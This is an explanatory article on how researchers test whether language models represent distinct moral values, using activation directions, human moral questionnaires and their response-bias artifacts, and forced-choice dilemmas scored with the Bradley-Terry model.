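# Identifying and separating the moral values that language models have learned

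## What would it mean for a language model to have several moral values?

A language model is a computer program that engineers train to continue text. It learns from an enormous body of human writing, which is full of praise and of blame for things like cruelty, cheating, disloyalty, insolence and indecency, so it can usually make a sensible moral remark when asked. This ability does not show whether the model represents cruelty and disloyalty separately, as different respects in which an act can be bad, or applies one general sense of good and bad to both. A moral dimension is one respect in which things can be morally better or worse that could in principle vary while the others stay fixed. Researchers want to know how many moral dimensions a model has and how closely they are related.

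Whether a model has one moral value or several matters in practice. A developer who wants a model to show more care without showing less respect for rules needs care and authority to be separable inside it. People disagree about morality partly because they weight its dimensions differently. In the United States, conservatives tend to score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberals tend to score slightly higher on care and fairness. A model with a single moral axis could represent that disagreement only as one side being better than the other.

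### Recognising, judging and acting

The statement that a model "values loyalty" can mean that it recognises loyalty, that it judges disloyalty wrong, or that it acts on loyalty. Suppose an employee discovers that a friend at work has padded an expense report. A model recognises loyalty if it can tell that the story concerns loyalty as well as honesty. It judges disloyalty wrong if it rates reporting the friend as bad to the extent that it is a betrayal. It acts on loyalty if, while working as the employee's assistant, it protects the friend even though doing so sets back some other goal. A historian of the Mafia can recognise loyalty expertly without thinking highly of it, and many people who do think highly of loyalty fail to act on it when that would mean giving something up.

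Labelling tasks test whether a model can recognise moral content. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assembled 16 datasets of tweets, news, arguments and survey items that already had moral labels, and had language models label them again. One tweet tells parents to teach their children to obey the law, and both the human annotators and the model labelled it as a case of authority. A model can get this right whether or not it judges obedience in children to be good. Scores also depend on the prompt, so a poor result may reflect the prompt more than the model. On Reddit comments, the F1 score for spotting authority (where 1 means no misses and no false alarms) was 0.21 with a separate prompt for each label and 0.43 with one prompt for all five labels. The separate prompts were tested on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the joint prompt on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

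Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, also provide evidence about recognition. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) separates detecting that a text has moral content from distinguishing one kind of moral content from another, and calls the step between them a transition from moral detection to moral understanding. "Understanding" seems too strong a word, because a model could sort texts about loyalty from texts about authority without error and still rate treason as acceptable.

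Questionnaires and short moral scenarios test judging. The researcher presents a statement such as "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country" and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. That item comes from a questionnaire for human respondents, introduced in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023). (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the populations psychologists have studied most.) Endorsing a principle and condemning a particular breach of it are both judging, but they can differ. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found "moral hypocrisy" in language models, meaning a mismatch between the abstract principles a model endorses and its verdicts on concrete cases.

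Evidence about action is harder to get. A forced choice, in which the model must give up one value to keep another, comes closer than a rating, because a respondent can rate every value five out of five. But a choice in a made-up story is still only a statement about what someone should do. A stricter test would give the model a task and check whether it sacrifices something the task rewards in order to act on a value. Human psychology offers some reason to expect a gap between stated values and action. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* addresses this problem with studies that measured people's general values using two standard moral questionnaires.

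In steering, researchers change a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction that they take to represent a value. This tests whether the direction affects the output at all. An effect can concern the model's judgments or its actions, depending on which output the researchers measure.

### The lists of dimensions in use

Any attempt to count a model's moral dimensions has to start with candidates, and researchers have mostly borrowed these from theories about people.

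| List | Entries | What the entries are |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Theory | care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | kinds of moral concern |
| Schwartz's basic human values | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | goals that guide behaviour, moral or otherwise |
| Morality as cooperation | family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness, property | solutions to recurring problems of cooperation |
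| ETHICS benchmark | deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice, commonsense | ethical theories and types of moral judgement |

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, dominates the research on language models. It divides moral values into categories called foundations. Care concerns emotional and physical harm to another person. Loyalty concerns cooperation with one's own group and competition with others. Authority concerns deference to legitimate leaders and the defence of tradition. Sanctity, which some versions call purity, concerns contamination of body or spirit. Fairness is the foundation whose definition is least settled. Atari and colleagues split it into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution), and people's scores on the two correlated at only .21 on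 average across 19 national samples. Other versions of the theory add liberty, which concerns resentment of domination.

The theory also sorts the foundations into two types. Care and fairness are individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are binding foundations, which hold groups together. The theory therefore predicts that foundations of the same type resemble each other more than foundations of different types, which researchers can test in addition to the number of categories.

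Moral Foundations Theory is a theory of human beings, and it has commitments that make no sense for a language model. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists four commitments: that some foundations are innate, that culture shapes them, that people make moral judgements quickly and intuitively, and that there are several irreducible moral principles. According to the theory's founders, the theory fails if any one of the four is false. A model has no evolutionary past, so the claim about innateness does not apply to it. Researchers can still use the theory's categories and its claim that there are several moral principles, and Reblitz-Richardson accordingly describes the choice of these foundations as pragmatic.

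Shalom Schwartz's theory covers more than morality. It includes hedonism and achievement, which few people would call moral values, though both can compete with moral ones. Schwartz arranged his ten values on a circle, in the order of the table, with compatible values adjacent and conflicting values opposite. Benevolence and universalism are adjacent to each other and opposite achievement and power. This arrangement gives a more detailed prediction than the two groups of foundations do, because it specifies which pairs of values should conflict.

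The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry developed the theory of morality as cooperation partly out of dissatisfaction with Moral Foundations Theory. He and his colleagues argue that Moral Foundations Theory counts some non-moral content as moral (such as sanctity and care), combines domains that should be separate, and leaves out others, such as heroism.

ETHICS, a test set for language models that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, has five parts of different kinds. Three are ethical theories, which explain right action in terms of duties (deontology), total well-being (utilitarianism) and good character (virtue ethics). Justice is closer to a topic, and the commonsense part collects everyday moral judgments. None of the five is a moral foundation, such as loyalty or care. A single betrayal can be a breach of duty, a cause of suffering and a sign of bad character, so a model that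 separates deontology from utilitarianism does not necessarily separate loyalty from care.

### Does it all come down to harm?

Some psychologists think that perceived harm underlies moral judgements about every value on these lists, a view called dyadic morality. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, traced moral judgement to a mental template with two parties, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, concede that the early claims went beyond the evidence and give a fuller version of the theory.

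Schein and Gray open with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man even though "gished" is a nonsense verb. Schein and Gray infer that people respond to the structure of the event, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. Their account has three ingredients: harm, the violation of a norm, and negative feeling. Someone who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but this hardly counts as immoral, and Schein and Gray think that is because there is no victim. They also expect that seeing an act as harmful makes it seem wrong, and vice versa.

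The harm theory and Moral Foundations Theory disagree about harmless wrongs. If people condemn acts that hurt nobody, such as private violations of sanctity, then something other than harm must explain their judgment. Defenders of the foundations have offered such cases, and they treat people's talk of harm in them as rationalisation after the fact. Schein and Gray reply that researchers stipulated that the acts were harmless but participants never accepted this, and that people do see victims when asked to respond quickly. They say the foundations are like genres of music, in that they are useful names for varieties of value but do not pick out separate mechanisms. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, extend the argument to cultural differences, which they attribute to differences in what people perceive as harmful. Pluralists are unconvinced.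 In an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, critics grant that the harm theory is parsimonious but ask whether its claims are too good to be true.

Schein and Gray define harm so broadly that the victim can be a group, a future generation or the environment, and the damage can be spiritual defilement. This makes it hard to say what a judgement not based on harm would look like, or what the theory predicts about a language model. Yu and colleagues use the degree of separation between foundations inside a model to test pluralism against harm-based accounts, and count clear separation as evidence for pluralism. That inference seems weaker than it looks, because Schein and Gray already accept that loyalty and purity are different varieties of value, much as jazz and folk are different varieties of music, and nobody would expect a model to confuse the two.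 Evidence against their theory would have to show that the foundations have nothing in common, or that what they have in common is something other than harm.

Surveys of people suggest that moral foundations are distinguishable but correlated. In *Moral Foundations and Obesity*, a study of weight stigma that used a Spanish version of the standard questionnaire, scores for care and fairness correlated at .66 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), and correlations among the three binding foundations were between .59 and .68. A single overall score still summarises people's answers poorly. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) review statistical models of the questionnaire and find that five correlated factors generally fit better than fewer, but still fit badly. In the original large sample, the five-factor model scored .824 on a fit index for which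 researchers usually want .95.

Zakharin and Bates's own model fits well in five samples with 11,496 participants in total. It needs seven foundations, with loyalty to clan separate from loyalty to country and purity separate from sanctity. Above these it needs an individualizing factor, a binding factor and a general factor that raises or lowers all the answers together. The general factor could be a broad concern with morality or a habit of agreeing with whatever statements are on the questionnaire. A common component found inside a language model would be ambiguous in the same way.

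How the foundations group together also varies by culture. In American data, the individualizing and binding foundations form two clear clusters. Atari and colleagues tested 19 other populations and found only one cluster in 16 of them. Ireland and New Zealand showed two, roughly along American lines, and Peru showed two with equality and purity on the same side. The original theory has better support on the number of foundations. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for at least five across 30 societies, although individual questions measured them differently in different places. The two-group structure is thus an unreliable standard for a language model, since a model that lacks it may still resemble most of humanity.

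### Activations and directions

Looking for moral dimensions inside a model requires some vocabulary. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list that the model computes at a given layer for a given token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads from a running activation and adds its own result to it, so that

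activation after the layer = activation before the layer + what the layer computes.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model that Reblitz-Richardson studied, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. Each token has its own activations, so researchers also need a rule for summarising a whole text. Yu and colleagues use the activation at the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all tokens. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so most of this evidence comes from openly released models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

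A list of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. The working hypothesis is that a concept such as care corresponds to a direction in this space, represented by a vector of length 1, and that activations shift along this direction when a text concerns care. The 2,048 dimensions are not themselves moral dimensions.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. Neutral sentences average (1, 0), sentences about care average (5, 3), and sentences about loyalty average (5, −3). Subtracting the neutral average leaves (4, 3) for care and (4, −3) for loyalty. Both have length 5, because 4² + 3² = 25, and dividing by 5 gives two directions:

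- care: (0.8, 0.6)
- loyalty: (0.8, −0.6)

This way of finding a direction is called difference in means. Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are by taking the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, it is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which here gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. A new text is scored by doing the same calculation with its activation and each direction. A sentence with activation (4, 1) scores 3.8 along care and 2.6 along loyalty, while the neutral average scores 0.8 on both, so the sentence looks moral on either measure and more like care than loyalty.

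The first entry, 0.8 in both directions, is their shared component. It separates moral sentences from neutral ones but does not distinguish care from loyalty. The second entry does that. Whether the shared component appears depends on the comparison texts. If the researcher finds the care direction by subtracting the loyalty average from the care average, and does the reverse for loyalty, the directions become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1, although the model has not changed. Reblitz-Richardson compares each foundation with matched neutral sentences, whereas Yu and colleagues compare it either with the remaining foundations or with breaches of social convention, so cosines from the two designs are not directly comparable.

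The toy example makes a cosine of 0.28 look ordinary, because two arbitrary directions in two dimensions often have a cosine that large. In 2,048 dimensions, random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with cosines typically only about 0.02 from zero. A cosine of 0.28 there is far larger than chance would produce, even though the two directions still differ in most respects.

### Three possible outcomes

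With directions for several foundations in hand, a researcher could find one of three arrangements, which Reblitz-Richardson names collapse, isolation and integration.

Collapse means that the values all share one moral axis. Their directions point nearly the same way, so the cosine between any two approaches 1. The model represents that something is moral, or morally bad, and the labels "care" and "loyalty" add no further information.

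Isolation means unrelated axes. The cosines sit near 0, and the model tells the foundations apart without representing anything that makes them all moral.

Values are integrated when their axes are distinct but share a component. The cosines between the axes then fall between 0 and 1. On Reblitz-Richardson's definition, the cosines should also vary in an organised way, with some pairs of foundations closer than others. The toy model's care and loyalty directions are distinct and share a component, but they can't show this variation because two directions have only one cosine between them.

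These arrangements have different consequences for anyone who wants to change a model. Suppose a researcher adds 5 units of the care direction to an activation. The loyalty score also rises by 5 if the two values share one axis, by 1.4 if their axes have a cosine of 0.28, and not at all if the axes are unrelated. Later layers may amplify or cancel this immediate side effect, so researchers need experiments to find out how the model's answers change.

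We can compare the qualitative pattern of these cosines with that of the human correlations, but we can't compare their magnitudes to judge whether a model's foundations are more or less distinct than a person's. A correlation of .66 between care and fairness describes how scores vary across a few hundred people, while a cosine describes the angle between two directions inside a single model.

We also cannot tell from the geometry what the shared part represents. It might be moral relevance, or perceived harm, as Schein and Gray would presumably expect. It might also be only emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral sentences about the same topics. In addition, directions that researchers extract by sorting texts mainly capture how a model recognises values. A model could have well-separated axes for recognising care and loyalty and still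 use a single axis of approval to judge both.

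## What do value questionnaires show about a model?

The easiest way to study a model's moral judgments is to give it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Researchers don't need access to the model's internals, so they can include closed models such as GPT and Claude, and they can compare the model's scores with those of human samples. Determining what the scores measure is much harder.

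### Giving a human questionnaire to a model

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two versions. The older MFQ-30 has six items per foundation. For three of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other three, they agree or disagree with a statement. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, have respondents add up the six answers for a score from 0 to 30 on each foundation. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on sanctity. The newer MFQ-2, by Atari and colleagues, has 36 items covering care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity (their name for sanctity), and researchers average the answers for each. Users of the MFQ-2 sometimes get this list wrong. For example, *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*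 (2025) describes it as measuring liberty and a single fairness foundation.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, describe specific cases instead of stating principles. In each of the 116 short scenes, someone violates one moral foundation or, for comparison, a mere social convention. In one scene about authority, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. Respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is, from "not at all" to "extremely".

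Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people by what matters to them, such as taking care of those they are close to. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Schwartz later divided his original ten values into 19, and the revised questionnaire has three items for each, 57 in total. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard scoring, which averages the three items for a value and then subtracts the respondent's average over all items.

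With a model, the researcher also has to choose between recording the number it writes and computing an expected rating from the probabilities it assigns to the possible numbers. If it gives "2" a probability of 0.3, "3" a probability of 0.5 and "4" a probability of 0.2, the expected rating is 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.9. A researcher who takes only the most probable answer would record a 3, just as they would for a model that gave "3" a probability of 0.99. Averaging many sampled answers estimates the expected rating, with some noise.

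Many providers do not reveal the probabilities of a model's possible answers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used them only for xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, because they were unavailable for the others, and averaged ten answers for each of the rest. Its formula adds up the three most likely options, weighted by probability, but does not rescale those probabilities to sum to 1, so scores are slightly low whenever the remaining options have some probability.

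### How model profiles differ from human ones

Kirgis gave the vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and compared their ratings with those of a representative American sample. The models roughly reproduced the human ranking of the foundations. On average, they judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. Within each company's range, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. All of these models are at least a year old, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

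The models were above the human average on some foundations and below it on others, so a general tendency to give high or low ratings can't produce this pattern. The models do seem to rate these scenes differently from humans.

The evidence on how the foundations correlate is less clear. In a Norwegian sample of 1,282 people, which *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses as its human reference, care and fairness correlated at .61, and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two groups were only .08 to .37. Kirgis also found strong correlations among the binding foundations across his models, but no strong correlation between care and fairness. Care correlated with sanctity and authority instead. By contrast, *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of .78 between care and fairness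 and concludes that models "successfully grasp" the two groups. We can't conclude much from either set of model correlations until we know what else might make scores rise and fall together.

### Principles and cases

If a loyalty score reflected a stable attitude, a model that endorsed loyalty in the abstract should also condemn betrayals. Nunes and colleagues gave models both the questionnaire and the vignettes, and Kirgis reports that they found significant inconsistencies between the two, the "moral hypocrisy" mentioned earlier. *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026) reports that the models were highly consistent within the questionnaire, so random answering does not explain the mismatch.

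In a bachelor's thesis, Lekkerkerker compared models' stated values with their chosen actions in 616 scenarios covering 56 of Schwartz's value items. In one task, the model rated how far it agreed with a value in a given context. In another, it picked one of six actions, from strongly in line with the value to strongly against it. One answer supported the value and the other opposed it in 62 scenarios for Gemma 2-2B, 199 for Llama 3.2-1B and 480 for Qwen 2.5-3B.

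In 477 of its 480 contradictions, Qwen rejected the value and then chose an action that served it, so "hypocrisy" is the wrong word for what it did. A model that tended to disagree with any value statement would produce the same result, whatever it would choose in the scenarios. Qwen did best of the three models on the thesis's other measure of agreement between values and actions, an F1 score (0.337, against 0.160 for Llama and 0.139 for Gemma). All three models are very small, but the Qwen result shows how researchers can mistake a model's habits in answering questions for evidence of its values.

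### When every value gets a yes

An invented example shows how much such a habit can distort the results. Eight models rate care, loyalty and authority on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Each model's real opinion of each value is either 3.5 or 2.5, and every combination of opinions occurs once, so the three opinions are uncorrelated across models. But four of the models add a point to every answer, and the other four subtract a point.

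| Model | Real opinion of care, loyalty, authority | Habit | Answers | Answers minus the model's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | +1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 | +1 | 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |
| C | 2.5, 3.5, 2.5 | +1 | 3.5, 4.5, 3.5 | −0.33, 0.67, −0.33 |
| D | 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | +1 | 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 | −0.33, −0.33, 0.67 |
| E | 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 | −1 | 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 |
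| F | 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 | −1 | 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.33, −0.67, 0.33 |
| G | 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 | −1 | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 |
| H | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | −1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The answers for any two values now correlate at .80, because the habit has a variance of 1 and each opinion has a variance of 0.25 (1 / 1.25 = 0.8). A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that models that value care also value loyalty and authority, and might suspect that a single moral attitude explained all three.

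Centring, which subtracts each model's mean from its scores, removes the habit, so Model B's centred scores are the same as they would be without it. But the three centred scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces the others down, and any two values now correlate at −.50 although the real correlation is zero. With k unrelated and equally variable values, the forced correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −.25 for five foundations but only about −.06 for Schwartz's 19 values. Centring therefore distorts the Portrait Values Questionnaire much less than it would distort the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

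Centring also gives models A and H identical scores, although A favours all three values and H favours none. Centred scores show a respondent's priorities but not how much it favours the values overall. Some bias also remains if the habit affects some items more than others.

Reversed items are a better remedy. If half the loyalty items praise loyalty and half disparage it, a real opinion pushes the two sets of answers in opposite directions, while a habit pushes them the same way. Model A would average 4.5 on the items praising loyalty and 3.5 on the items disparaging it. Adding half the difference to the midpoint gives its opinion (3 + 0.5 = 3.5), and subtracting the midpoint from the average of the two gives its habit (4 − 3 = 1). Model H would average 1.5 and 2.5, which gives an opinion of 2.5 and a habit of −1. MFQ-30 scoring adds up the answers without reversing any, so the scores can't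 separate opinion from habit.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used this method on 56 instruction-tuned models. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. On a 300-item personality questionnaire, people who scored high on the forward items for neuroticism tended to score low on the reversed ones, with a correlation of −.82. Across the models, the correlation was +.68. If r is this correlation, the habit accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, the habit's share ranged from 9 to 16% for people and from 81 to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number to every item.

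Psychologists usually consider a scale reliable if its items correlate with one another, but this check does not reveal the problem. On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' reliability coefficients were between .85 and .96, which would normally count as excellent. On scales with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, the correlations among items fell to about zero.

Models can lean towards disagreeing as well as agreeing. Meyer and colleagues found bias in both directions. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studied 37,975 variations of survey-style questions and found a lean towards "no" in English, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

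These percentages come from a single personality questionnaire and may not carry over exactly to moral ones. They also concern only differences between models, so the analysis would not detect a strong concern for care if all 56 models shared it. This criticism therefore undermines Kirgis's correlations between foundations, but not necessarily his comparison with the human average.

### Do the answers have the human structure?

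We can compare a model's loyalty score with a person's only if the questionnaire items relate to loyalty in the same way for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In the usual statistical model, the answer to an item equals a baseline, plus a loading multiplied by the respondent's level of the trait, plus noise. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that researchers can estimate the baselines and loadings separately for people and for models and test whether they differ. A weaker form of invariance requires only equal loadings.

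*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that tested three language models on personality questionnaires. The five human personality factors did not appear in the results, even where the reliability coefficients looked good.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models with 45 questionnaires, including the MFQ-30 and a Schwartz survey. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores, across questionnaires on traits as different as empathy and need for closure. For the MFQ-30 alone, their procedure retained two factors, whereas the theory has five foundations. The number alone does not show that these factors are the individualizing and binding groups. The exact number also deserves little weight, because the analysis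 used only 34 models with complete answers to 32 items, and two of those items are attention checks that do not count towards any foundation.

Models that stand in for human survey respondents show a similar excess of common variance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested recent models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and Mistral Large 3, on four questionnaires, including measures of work performance and engagement. On all four, the general factor's share of the common variance was 0.08 to 0.12 higher for models than for people. A factor structure can also easily look human. On the engagement questionnaire, the similarity between the models' factors and the human ones averaged .859, where 1 is a perfect match, but random comparisons averaged .764.

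Factor analysis across models describes how models differ from one another, so even a perfect analysis would not settle whether one model has several moral values. If developers who train their models to stress care also train them to stress fairness, care and fairness will correlate across models, although the two may be separate within each model. Finding out whether they are separate in a single model requires studying variation within that model.

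Rozen and colleagues obtained such variation by giving the 57 Schwartz items 300 times to each of six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). They used the correlations to map each model's values and measured the map's distance from the human one, with 0 meaning a perfect fit. With a plain prompt, the distance was between 0.42 and 0.92, and the models either gave almost identical answers each time or answered inconsistently about the same value. The distance fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when each prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as one who obeys all rules and laws.

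The prompts never said how such a person would rate the other 18 values, so the models must have learned which values tend to go together in people. That is substantial knowledge about people, but a model could have it without holding those values itself. A good novelist could likewise fill in the questionnaire for 300 characters and reproduce the human map without sharing most of the characters' values.

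### Wording, order, language and personas

Other changes to the prompt also move the scores. Earlier work reviewed in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* found that answers shift towards the socially desirable end, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as a model answers more items in one conversation. An item's position can therefore affect its score even if its wording stays the same. Asking each item in a new conversation avoids this but does not remove the response habit. Meyer and colleagues varied whether earlier items were visible, whether they read probabilities or generated text, and which end of the scale came first. In all ten conditions, the apparent reliability still depended heavily on the proportion of reversed items.

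A model's answers also depend on the language of the questionnaire. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) ran the MFQ-2 on four models in eight languages, with 100 runs per language to separate differences between languages from random variation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the older questionnaire in six languages and found that Hindi prompts raised sanctity relative to the other foundations, while Chinese prompts produced fairly high scores on all five. The paper treats these profiles as a diagnostic aid, not as evidence of the models' internal moral orientations. That caution seems right, since translation can change an item's meaning as well as the model's answer.

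Personas have an especially visible effect on questionnaire scores. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes how stable a model's ratings are (robustness) from how far a persona moves its foundation scores (susceptibility). Averaged over the models, one persona raised authority and sanctity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations. In Lekkerkerker's experiment, however, personas built from the foundations did not reliably reduce contradictions between stated values and chosen actions. The number of contradictions fell in 45 of 64 profiles for Qwen, but in only 16 for Gemma and 13 for Llama.

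### What does a loyalty score measure?

Psychologists group some questionnaire items under "loyalty" because the items seem to concern loyalty and because people who endorse one tend to endorse the others. The second reason is a fact about people and may not hold for models.

One MFQ-2 item is about being upset when people have no loyalty to their country. A model might give it a low rating because it places little value on patriotism, or because it avoids claiming to be upset about anything. Plisiecki and colleagues found that their dominant component partly reflects how readily a model attributes inner experiences to itself, and partly how socially desirable an answer is. Two models with the same view of patriotism could therefore get different loyalty scores.

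The vignettes do not mention the respondent's feelings, but they have other problems. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty scenes often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value, so a lenient rating might reflect a high regard for honesty. In another scene, the American ambassador mocks Americans while in Britain. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a Polish study, changed this to the Polish ambassador in Germany so that the insult would target the respondents' own group. A language model has no country, so it is unclear how to adapt the scene for one.

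Defenders of questionnaires reply that critics hold models to a standard that people fail. Iurino and Saucier had trouble fitting the five foundations to a short form of the questionnaire in 27 countries. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, likewise points out that the survey index it relies on lacks invariance across countries, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. The reply is fair against critics who dismiss model scores merely because the factor structure differs. It does not answer Meyer and colleagues, who found that the correlation between forward and reversed items had a different sign in models than in people.

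Another reply is that scores can be meaningful if they predict something outside the questionnaire. *GYROval* cites proposals to validate model scores in this way, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that values measured by questionnaire often differ from those that models express in open-ended conversation. *Value Portrait* (2025) instead selects new items by checking that people's answers to them correlate with their scores on established value questionnaires. This improves the items, but it shows what they measure in people, not in models.

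Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions, since the problem may be that the questionnaires were written for people. They suggest reversing the response scale on half the items, which would separate a model's opinions from its answering habits without rewriting any items, though nobody has yet tested this.

Researchers who steer models often use value questionnaires more modestly, to compare a model's scores before and after a change. If the model's habit of agreeing with statements stays the same, subtracting one score from the other cancels it out. But an intervention meant to increase care could also make the model agree more with everything, and on a questionnaire without reversed items that would look like a rise in care, loyalty and authority.

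## What do choices between values show about a model's priorities?

To study a model's priorities, researchers give it dilemmas that force it to choose between two values. Equal ratings can't show which value the model would give up for the other, and unequal ratings may not reflect its priorities. If a model rates honesty 5 and loyalty 4, it may put honesty first, or the loyalty items may make stronger claims.

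An employee whose friend padded an expense report has to choose between honesty and loyalty when a manager asks what happened. Telling the manager would be honest, and covering for the friend would be loyal. A model's answer shows which value it chose in this case, but a priority is a tendency to choose the same value across many cases.

### Writing the dilemmas

The researcher lists the values and writes several scenarios for each pair. Seven values make 21 pairs, and 16 make 120. If one side of a scenario is plainly right, or just better written, the model's choice reveals little about its values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) therefore screens its generated scenarios with language models, which check that the two sides conflict, that both are about equally defensible, and that the wording favours neither.

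The researcher also varies the stakes. The friend might have claimed an extra $20 or an extra $20,000, and might be reprimanded or fired. Suppose a model multiplies each value's weight by the stakes for that value and picks the value with the larger product. If honesty has a weight of 2 and loyalty a weight of 1, the model chooses honesty when the stakes are equal. When the stakes for loyalty are three times as large, it chooses loyalty (3 against 2), although its weights have not changed. A researcher who used only scenarios with such unequal stakes would wrongly conclude that the model gives loyalty more weight than honesty.

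Each dilemma should appear with its options in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position. The same rate of choices can also mean different things depending on whether the researcher repeated one dilemma or used many. If a model chooses honesty in 80 of 100 runs of one dilemma, its choice in that dilemma is inconsistent. If it chooses honesty in 80 of 100 different dilemmas, it may still choose consistently within each one and rank loyalty higher in the other 20.

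### From choices to strengths

Researchers usually turn such choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a strength s. The probability P of choosing honesty over loyalty is

P = e^s(honesty) / (e^s(honesty) + e^s(loyalty)),

and rearranging gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(honesty) − s(loyalty).

If a model chooses honesty over loyalty 80% of the time, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the difference in strength is ln 4, or about 1.39. Only differences matter, so we can set loyalty to 0 and honesty to 1.39.

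Now suppose the same language model chooses loyalty over authority 60% of the time. Their scores then differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which puts authority at −0.41. The Bradley-Terry model can now predict the choice between honesty and authority before anyone has tested that pair. Their scores differ by 1.79, which gives odds of 6 to 1, so the language model should choose honesty about 86% of the time.

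If honesty won only 55% of the time, the prediction would be badly wrong, but the choices would still follow one order, with honesty above loyalty and loyalty above authority. Data can depart from the Bradley-Terry model without containing a cycle, as *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains.

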